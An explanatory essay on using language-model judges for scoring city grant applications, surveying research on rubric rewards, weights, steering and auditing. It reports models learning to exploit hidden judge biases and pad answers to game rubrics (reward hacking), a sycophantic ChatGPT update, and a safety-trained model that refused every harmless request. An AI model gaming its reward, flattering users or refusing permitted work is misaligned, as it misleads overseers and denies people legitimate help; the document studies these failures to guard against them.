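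In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to see whether a model would find them. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The model wasn't told about the bonus, but it learned to exploit the feature in six of eight runs, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

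The model found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. In health questions, it began exploiting a bias toward blessings at step 68 and one toward self-praise at step 460. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but the experiment shows that a model can find a judge's hidden preferences from scores alone. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

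### Comparing the remedies

A better judge is worth paying for, but the panel's verdicts suggest that it isn't enough. Another remedy, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the rubric could put the hospital instruction and three easier items in one group, for 8 points, and the other five items in a second group, for 5. The answer that never mentions the hospital would then get 5/13, or 0.38, while the one with the instruction and the three easier items would still get 0.62. Each criterion can veto its own group's points, but the group scores are still added together.

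The researchers compared several rewards on medical questions. The table gives averages over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Score on criteria like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
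| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A failure clause cancels a group's credit if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria, which is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the loss. But even the best version recovered less than 40%, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics leave important things out, could still account for much of the loss. With grouping, the model could still raise its score by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as before training.

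Letting the judge give one overall score did as well as grouping, much as Gunjal and colleagues had found. Either may work for training, but grouping has the advantage in a public decision of showing which requirement failed.

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tested random selection of criteria. At each training step, code randomly removes some criteria and scores every answer to a question on the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time. They tracked progress on new questions with both the cheap training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions without dropout, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

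Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, they fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed. Removing near-duplicate criteria together helped more, because otherwise a remaining copy keeps rewarding the same trick. Most of the comparisons use one run per setting.

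Adjusting the weights seems a poor substitute. In the dropout experiments, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers did worse than applying no remedy, and new weights didn't help in the table above either.

Developers can also repair the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad answers that earn full marks and another revise the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks because the rubric only requires it to name Paris as the capital of France. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. Models trained with the repaired rubrics scored best on 13 of 15 measures.

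Accuracy rose only to 71.7% when a model described possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer that exploited them. The city could copy the full method with little effort by asking a model to write an application for a useless project that scores above 60. However, the experiment didn't directly measure gaming during training, and a model decided which defects were real.

The remedies can be combined, and some simpler measures may matter more. In science, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have preserved far more than dropout did later on. To find that peak, developers need a second, better judge or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues derived from the model's own probabilities, which came within 100 steps of it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained to imitate good answers to the same kinds of question, with no reward to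 maximise, ended with an appropriateness of 66.3, higher than where it started.

### Choosing weights to suit a favourite

Officials and councillors can get the result they want by choosing the weights, without changing any scores. Suppose three applications compete for the last grant, and someone who has seen their scores proposes the weights. The table lists scores and weights in the order need, feasibility, cost realism.

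| Application | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80, 40, 70) | **66** | 62 | 64 |
| B (60, 70, 60) | 63 | **64** | 63 |
| C (50, 50, 90) | 58 | 58 | **66** |

Each of these sets of weights is defensible, and each produces a different winner. Honest errors in the weights often make little difference to the result, but someone who has seen the scores can look for changes that alter it.

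*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) calls this kind of distortion a motivational bias, meaning that what people want influences what they judge to be true or important. The bias can be unconscious. A preference for one option can distort the weights, probabilities and estimated consequences, and can lead people to leave rival options off the list.

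Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence that people skew weights in this way, perhaps because a councillor who raises the weight on feasibility to help a friend produces the same number as one who sincerely cares about feasibility. They recommend involving stakeholders with different views and holding people accountable for their judgments. They also expect organisations to exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest. But they consider all motivational biases hard to correct, and note that researchers have hardly tested the usual remedies.

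Fixing the weights before anyone sees the applications addresses the cause more directly than their remedies do, since it is hard to favour an option you don't know about. The council can still use swing weighting by illustrating the low and high levels with last year's applications. The trade-offs between points then stay valid whatever applications arrive.

Councillors may still guess who will apply. A group that applies every year with a flawless budget would benefit from a high weight on cost realism. The council could ask each member to submit weights separately and publish the winners under each set, so that residents can see which grants depended on one member's weights.

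Committing to the weights early also stops the council from responding to something important it learns from the applications. The council could allow a change by recorded vote and publish the results under both the old and the new weights. It could then still make justified changes, and the published results would make a self-serving change embarrassing.

The council should also fix the veto level, the funding line, the judge model and the wording of its questions. Even with fixed weights, an official could rerun the judge until a favourite application passes. In the earlier calculation with five independent scores, an application that deserved 57 had a 25% chance of passing the funding line of 60 through random error. With five separate runs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Code should therefore run the judge a set number of times and average the results.

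### A judge that leans towards an outcome

The judge model could also bias a decision by changing the component scores. For example, an application might deserve 60 on need, 50 on feasibility and 60 on cost realism, for a total of 57. If the judge adds 3 points to each score, the total rises to 60 and the application gets funded. A 3-point change on one application would be hard to notice, and the log would still show the code applying the council's formula correctly.

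Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reporting that language models recognise and favour their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. If the city's judge has this bias, applicants who draft with the same model gain an advantage unrelated to their projects.

A judge can also be lenient for reasons other than self-preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared an outside judge with one from the same family as the training judge. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half after, the related judge passed answers that the outside judge failed. The answers came from a different family of models, so this wasn't self-preference. Training had probably tuned them to weaknesses that the related judges share.

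None of these experiments shows a judge model deliberately adjusting component scores to get a particular decision. The closest evidence comes from the code-review experiment, in which three of four systems gave lower probabilities of failure, on average, when failures cost more. That doesn't establish that they lowered the probabilities to get the patches approved.

Blind elicitation is an easy precaution against both kinds of shift. The prompt leaves out earlier scores, the weights, the funding line, the applicant's name and any mention of what happens to low scorers. Without the funding line, the judge can't calculate how many points an application needs.

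The city can test whether knowing the cutoff affects the judge's scores by scoring the same applications twice, once with a sentence saying that anything above 60 gets funding and once without it. If the scores differ by more than they do between identical runs, the cutoff is affecting them.

Leaving the formula out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge is blind. An application for city money makes its purpose obvious, and the model's training data may include the published weights. Narrow questions leave less room for this information to affect the answers. A reviewer can easily catch a false answer about whether the file contains a signed lease, but not a feasibility score of 53 that should have been 50.

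Adding a judge from another developer may help reveal a preference, but the two judges can disagree sharply. When two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The city would need human reviewers to find out which judge, if either, to trust.

### How much of the formula to keep secret

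The city could hide the formula from applicants too, which would keep them from tailoring their applications to its weights. But residents then couldn't see how much need counts, and a refused applicant couldn't check the sum, so the city would lose much of what it wanted from a formula.

Secrecy is also weak protection against anyone who gets many attempts. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments found most of the planted biases without seeing the judge's instructions. A consultant with fifty clients would learn faster than an applicant who gets one score a year, and anyone can ask a language model for a hundred drafts, score them with a similar judge and submit the best one. People with friends at city hall might learn the weights anyway, so secrecy could favour the well connected.

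The rules for heart transplants could not realistically be kept secret, because hospitals need to know how their patients are ranked. Openness also helped researchers measure how doctors responded to a rule change, since the change took effect on a known date and a national registry recorded each patient's treatment.

A reasonable compromise is to publish everything that expresses a value and delay details that mainly help with gaming. The criteria, weights, vetoes and funding line would be public from the start, but the exact wording of the judge's questions could stay secret until the deadline. The city could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions at the start (a short code that changes if they do), then release the questions after the deadline so that anyone can check they weren't altered. The city should give refused applicants their scores and the reasons for them, but it shouldn't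 offer a website that scores drafts before the deadline.

Random selection would let the city publish even the questions in advance. It could list twenty, then draw twelve by public lottery after the deadline and use the same twelve for every applicant. The dropout results suggest a modest benefit from leaving some criteria out, but removing 60% of them did slightly worse than removing none. The city should keep vetoes out of the lottery and draw a set number of questions for each attribute, so that chance doesn't change the council's weights. Applicants would have to prepare for all twenty questions, and anyone could still recompute the totals after the draw.

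## Does changing a weight change behaviour as intended?

Suppose residents complain that the city funds projects nobody can build, and the council moves 0.1 of weight from need to feasibility. The code recomputes every total from the stored scores, so the change takes effect immediately and exactly.

Developers also put weights in the rewards they use to train language models. Changing one of these weights affects behaviour less directly, because the trained model answers new questions without any formula and the weight matters only through what the model has learned. Lowering a weight may change the model's behaviour a lot, hardly at all, or in a way nobody measured.

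### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI wanted a chatbot that would refuse dangerous requests politely but still answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke this policy into yes/no statements called propositions, such as whether a reply apologises, refuses or criticises the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and code added the results to an ordinary reward for helpfulness:

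total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φᵢ is the probability of one proposition or of a combination of them. To fit the weights, the team generated four replies of known quality to each request. For a dangerous request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. For each pair of replies, the fitting procedure minimised

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

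which is zero once the better reply leads by at least a point. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's prompts. Refitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Members of the team then judged replies from three large models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
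|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With people's safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules clearly beat the safety ratings on harmless requests, but their lead over helpfulness training in the combined score could be due to chance. The evidence for a safety gain is stronger on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where the share of safe replies rose from 69% to 96% on OpenAI's own measure and from 86% to 95% on Meta's.

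The safety ratings were originally skewed towards refusal, though nobody had intended this. An earlier model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because too few of the rated examples showed a refusal as a bad reply. The team had to add such examples by hand before making the comparison above.

Mu and colleagues also tested larger weights. In a smaller model, they replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones, then multiplied them all by ten. Safe replies rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. (Two column headings in the appendix seem to be swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.) The team could use the formula to calculate exactly how each reward would change, but not to predict that style would respond so much more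 than the decision to refuse.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

OpenAI's rules covered only refusals. In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues tried to cover most of what an assistant does, so that developers could change one behaviour without changing the rest. They started from Claude's constitution, a long public document in which Anthropic describes how its models should act.

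A Claude model turned the document into rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. The team then had models revise the items repeatedly, aiming for one behaviour per item and a score that always rises with that behaviour. An item on political balance became two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. A single balance score would have been the same for an answer that argued both sides and one that argued neither.

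Some behaviours can't be identified from a single answer. For example, praise for a poem may be sincere, or it may be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. To test for sycophancy, the grader gets a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores whether the model's assessment changes.

The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm or being helpful. Many rarely apply, so Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 that varied enough in at least one of their tests or that they planned to steer. The cut-off was the entropy, a measure of variety, of a yes/no item that applies to 10% of answers:

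−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

They worked with three fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a pool of candidate answers on the 89 items. It also ranked the answers by how well they fitted the constitution, picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. The weights came from a Plackett–Luce model, which gives the probability that a judge picks answer *y* as

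exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

Here *r* is the weighted sum of an answer's scores, and the sum in the denominator covers every answer still in the pool. When only two answers remain and one leads by 2 points, it should win about 88% of the time. The fitted weights are those that make the model's actual rankings most probable.

To steer a model, the team changed a few weights in the scoring formula, had code pick the highest-scoring candidate answer to each training prompt, and then fine-tuned the model on those answers. The prompts and candidate answers stayed the same, so a new weight could affect training only by changing which answers the code picked.

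Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 4 on helpfulness and a refusal scores 0, while the other items favour the refusal by 2 points. The refusal wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is below 0.5. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 changes nothing for this prompt, but raising it to 0.6 puts the full answer into the training data. Other prompts switch at other weights, so the model's overall behaviour can still change gradually.

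### Which effects spilled over

The political weight rewarded right-leaning arguments and penalised left-leaning ones by the same amount. Raising it made all three models more conservative on US political questions, including those on seven topics left out of training. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range the team found among other companies' models.

Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made answers more helpful but also more harmful. The test used requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also less safe, so some conflict was unavoidable. By adjusting the weights, the team could choose a balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new preferences.

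Gaebler and colleagues then varied both weights together. The political weight had little effect on harmfulness. The helpfulness weight mostly kept the models in the same political order, but it made some of them more liberal, especially Gemma when the political weight was strongly conservative. The researchers expected some interaction because judgments about harm are partly political. Still, a developer who only wanted a more helpful model could have changed its politics without noticing.

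General knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable across the settings, though some trained models scored below the untrained ones. Each test had only 200 questions, so it could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although Gemma had ranked the answers by a constitution that discourages sycophancy. To correct this, the team penalised sycophancy in all three models and had them rate poems and mathematical solutions after the user claimed to like or dislike the work. The penalty greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings, including for written arguments, which weren't in the training data. The penalty also applied to moving away from the user's opinion. Without this, a model could presumably have lowered its sycophancy score by contradicting people.

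In the last experiment, models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people with female or male names. The researchers corrupted the preference labels to varying degrees, and in the most extreme case every label favoured the stereotype. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, and it spread to film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item on treating people differently by gender, but none on which gender should get which job, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype.

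That comparison was somewhat uneven. The team fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 hiring comparisons alone, but fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of those comparisons plus uncorrupted rankings from the other three tests, which may have diluted the bias.

The results are encouraging, but they come from one training run per setting and from pools of answers that the team deliberately made varied. The models could not search for answers that exploit the rubric, whereas models in the gaming experiments did. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their weights would control behaviour as well under reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

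### Steering decisions without retraining

Using weights in a running system avoids the uncertainty of training, but only if code applies them. Many systems instead put the target in the prompt and let the model apply it. In the emergency-triage study, strong models closely followed a stated cost ratio, but values such as fairness are harder to express as one number.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested the prompted version on 62 medical triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. The prompt defined the attribute and told the model to act as someone high or low on it. In one scenario, a car hits a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Someone high on moral desert treats the other person first, because that person behaved better.

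With no target, Llama 2 13B matched the intended choice about half the time. Prompting it with a target raised this to 80% for high targets and 76% for low ones. Sampling five answers under the high-target instruction and five under the low-target one, then counting answers given under the opposite instruction as votes against a choice, raised the figures to 83% and 86%. The same steps barely helped Falcon 7B, and all the models tested are now old.

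*ALIGN*, by Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), compared prompting with option scoring on the same scenarios. Four newer models given the target in the prompt averaged 66% to 75%. Two versions of Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value, scored each option separately and averaged 81% and 83%. But both got only 50% on fairness, no better than a system that ignores the target. The fairness result is rough because it is based on only six scenarios.

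Prompting a model to answer like a particular group can also make its answers less like that group's. When Ravichandran and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer opinion surveys like people who earn at least $100,000, its agreement with that group fell from 70% to 56%.

A larger comparison comes from Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*. The model scored every available answer on each attribute from 0 to 1, and code picked the answer with the smallest distance from the target:

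√[(score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …]

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.8 on length, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.2. For a user who wants a helpful, short answer, the target scores are 1 and 0. A's distance from the target is 0.81 and B's is 0.36, so the code picks B, the closer answer. If the user wants a long answer instead, the target becomes 1 and 1, the distances become 0.22 and 0.85, and the code picks A without another call to the model. In one of the two datasets, the code used the same stored scores for all 3,125 possible targets.

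| Dataset and model | Target in the prompt | Model scores, code picks |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Answer quality, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Answer quality, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The prompted version did especially badly when the target was low on everything, probably because training had taught the models to prefer good answers. With targets on all five quality attributes, it did no better than guessing. Showing it solved examples didn't help much, so the advantage of scoring seems to come from dividing the work between model and code, not just from the examples the scoring version received.

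Still, 68% is modest, given that guessing between two answers would get 50%. The code applied every target exactly, so the remaining mistakes came from the scores. The distance rule also treats every attribute as equally important and penalises an answer for exceeding its target, which the city wouldn't want for need or feasibility. Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work.

### Why a weight can miss

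Changing a weight has no effect on a ranking if the scores it multiplies are all the same. If every shortlisted application scores 70 on cost realism, the council can double the weight on cost realism or remove it and the order will stay the same.

In training, how much the scores vary matters even when they differ. A popular method called GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, and reinforces those whose total reward is above the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward influences this signal. For uncorrelated rewards with equal weights, the correlation between reward *i* and the signal is

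σᵢ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i*. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98. The official who stretched the scale for need and kept the old weight made the same mistake.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them raised that to 69%. *CorrGRPO (2026)* adds that a reward on a large scale can also change how strongly a whole group of answers affects training, even when the relative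 weights stay the same.

Equalising the spread doesn't guarantee that changing a weight will change behaviour as intended. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) trained a model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under a length limit. Even when they had equalised the spread, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Staying under the limit is much easier than answering correctly, so the model learned to do that first under almost any weight.

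The remedy was to give the length reward only to answers that were also correct. Lowering the weight on length then steadily produced more overlong answers, as intended. With the weight at 1, the new rule also raised accuracy on the hard problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Changing a weight also has less effect when criteria overlap. Suppose the council removes need from its list of four equally weighted criteria but keeps community impact, which measures much the same thing. The council meant to reduce need's influence to zero, but its real influence only falls from a half to a third.

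Adding a new reward can also weaken an existing reward's effect on behaviour. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone.

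### A fair test of steering

A test that measures only the target behaviour would miss most of these problems. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They split the error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested).

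Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model's version scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3, and the text moved by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, in total, so the side effect is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

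The best median side effect among the models in the main comparison was about that bad, at 0.72. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount but not much better at leaving the rest alone. They tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read, and they struggled with requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Chang and colleagues sampled goals evenly because a test built from common requests would contain few of this kind. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, are no longer current.

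Training helped, but the result depended on which error it targeted. The table gives averages for a small Llama model on a simpler, two-attribute test. Lower averages are better.

| Error that training reduced | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
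| Total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's side effects look small partly because it copied the original text in 13% of cases. Copying causes no side effects, but it also fails to make the intended change, so a fair test has to report both kinds of error.

*Does Steering Break Your Model? (2026)* proposes checking language quality, general abilities and safety as well as the target behaviour, and testing whether the effect carries over to new cases. Gaebler and colleagues did several of these checks, but reported the effect of one weight on another only for politics and helpfulness. They could extend the test by scoring the trained models' new answers on all 89 items before and after each change, using a different judge and several training runs.

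The city has a much easier test. Before adopting a new weight, it can rerun last year's decisions with that weight and check whether the applications that drop out are the projects nobody could build.

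## What can an auditor check, and what stays hidden?

To rerun last year's decisions with a new weight, the city needs only last year's scores. An auditor who wants to know whether those scores were right needs a fuller record. For each decision, the city should keep:

- the application exactly as the model received it, after any conversion or shortening
- the full wording of each question, including the scale and any examples
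- the model's name, version and settings
- every raw answer, including repeated and failed calls, and the score that code took from it
- the weights, vetoes and funding line in force that day, and the version of the code
- the outcome, and who authorised any exception

An auditor needs the model's raw answers because code can misread them. If the model replies "7 out of 10" and the code stores a 7 on a scale of 100, the auditor can't find the mistake from the stored scores alone.

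*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a similar record for a small model that answers yes, no or "to be determined". Each entry holds an identifier for the input, the model version, the probability of each answer, the threshold, the policy version and the final outcome. A reviewer can then apply a new threshold to old cases without rerunning the model. The input identifier is useful only if someone also keeps the file it refers to.

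Exceptions should have their own entry in the log. If the council waives the feasibility veto for a flooded school, the log should show a feasibility of 10 and a waiver, not a feasibility of 60. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) makes the same distinction for hiring software. Waiving a requirement can change the decision, but the candidate still lacks the qualification.

### Same code, different judgments

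Rerunning the code on the stored scores for the city's first application confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the model. If the model scored the application again, it might give 70, 35 and 65 instead of 80, 40 and 70. The same code would then return 58.5 and refuse the grant.

Engineers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word instead of sampling. Some variation can remain, so Roy and colleagues still ran each model 20 times on each résumé at that setting.

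Changing the model can cause a larger shift. On a scale from 0 to 100, the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A funding line of 60 could therefore be lenient with one model and strict with another, even with the same code and published formula.

### Checking scores against experts

The auditor can start by drawing 50 applications at random and having experienced reviewers score their feasibility without seeing the model's scores. Suppose the model scores 4 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√50, or 1.7, so the true average difference is probably between 1 and 7 points. With a weight of 0.3, a 4-point difference adds 1.2 to the total. That could change the outcome for an application that scored 61 but not for one that scored 75.

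A random sample can reveal a steady bias but often misses rare, serious errors. If the model badly misjudges 2% of applications, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁵⁰). The auditor should therefore draw extra cases from just above and just below the funding line, where errors do the most harm. Two reviewers should score each application, because the model can't be expected to agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other.

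### Finding what would flip the decision

Sensitivity analysis shows which errors would have mattered. The first application passed by 6 points, so the auditor can divide 6 by each weight to find how far that score could fall before the result changes. To test a weight, the auditor changes it and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other.

| Attribute | Score | City refuses if the score is | Weight | City refuses if the weight is |
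|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 80 | below 68 | 0.5 | below 0.29 |
| Feasibility | 40 | below 20 | 0.3 | above 0.46 |
| Cost realism | 70 | below 40 | 0.2 | (no weight changes the result) |

The need score is the one to check first, because a 12-point error in it would reverse the decision. The decision is more sensitive to the weight on feasibility than to the larger weight on need. A change of 0.16 in the feasibility weight would reverse it, compared with 0.21 for need.

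The auditor needs to know how large the model's errors usually are to interpret these figures. If reviewers' scores for need often differ from the model's by 12 points, this grant decision could easily have gone the other way. If they rarely differ by more than 5, an error in that score probably didn't change the decision.

The table also changes only one score at a time, so it understates the danger from errors that shift several scores in the same direction. A drop of just over 6 points in all three scores would also reverse the decision, and the halo effect makes such shared errors likely.

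### Changing one fact

An auditor can also check a single decision with the small edits that can reveal a halo effect. Suppose the auditor replaces a signed lease with a letter from a landlord who is still deciding, then has the model score each version ten times. If individual feasibility scores have a standard deviation of 5, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2, so the auditor can't reliably detect a change of less than about 4 points.

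Roy and colleagues ran a large audit of this type on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with résumés that met exactly the required qualifications, then removed some or added preferred ones. When asked whether each qualification was present, all four open models tested reliably detected additions. They detected removals much less reliably, from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A city that checks only whether a new lease raises the feasibility score could miss that losing one doesn't lower it.

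A decision can also stay the same while the scores change. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé, yet the model shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. An auditor could see that change in stored scores but not in the yes-or-no answers.

Weaker judges may barely respond to changes in the answer or the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a small, old model 493 pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites.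 Even so, a city using a cheap judge should run this test first.

In the experiment with small changes to scientific claims, Chen and colleagues found that all seven judges were better at noticing changes that made a claim broader than changes that made it firmer. If judges read applications the same way, they might catch a change from "one street" to "the whole district" but miss a change from "we hope to open in May" to "we will open in May".

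Average results can hide unequal treatment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model did not significantly penalize any demographic group of freelancers on average, but weighted experience, skills and price somewhat differently depending on the group. These differences were small compared with the main effects of those factors. An auditor who changed only the names would probably have missed them.

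Roy and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B gave a score of 85 to each of two résumés that were identical except for the surname. With the same two qualifications removed from both, one scored 55 and the other 78. The researchers picked this pair out afterwards and found no significant effect of surnames overall, so the difference may be noise. It is still a good reason to change a name and a qualification together when auditing a model.

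### Concept leakage

A score can agree with the experts and still contain information that its label doesn't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models. These neural networks first score an input on named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predict an outcome from those scores. The city's system has the same two steps, but people set its weights, while a concept bottleneck model usually learns them.

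*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a score leaks information about the outcome when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept *i*, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and Y is the outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So a feasibility score leaks if it carries more information about the outcome than the project's real feasibility does. Scores can also leak information about each other, as when an estimate of cost realism partly reflects need.

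Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a model's probabilities can easily carry information that the true labels don't. They trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. They then used these probabilities to predict whether digits were odd or even, on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true labels couldn't help, since the answer to both questions was always no. The model's probabilities gave 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

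The first network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers, but its probability for "4" depended on how much a digit resembled a 4, and this resemblance helped identify the digit. Someone who read the prediction as evidence about 4s and 5s would have been wrong.

Their second experiment more closely resembles the council's problem of an incomplete list. The outcome depended on three independent facts, but the researchers gave the model labels for only two. A predictor given the true values of those two could rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. When it was given the model's scores for the same two facts instead, it did so 99.9% of the time. Training the model to predict the outcome had also put information about the third fact into the two scores.

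Suppose the council forgets to ask whether an applicant has ever finished a project. A judge model might still factor that history into its score for "feasibility", or even "cost realism". This might improve decisions, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is worth having. But an applicant refused with a feasibility score of 30 could spend a year improving their plan when the low score was due to their history.

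Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the model gave a score of 30 partly because of the missing track record and partly because it overlooked the lease. An official finds the lease and raises the score to 70. The total rises by exactly 12 points, as the formula requires, but the correction also removes the effect of the missing track record, without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### Recognising the type instead of the evidence

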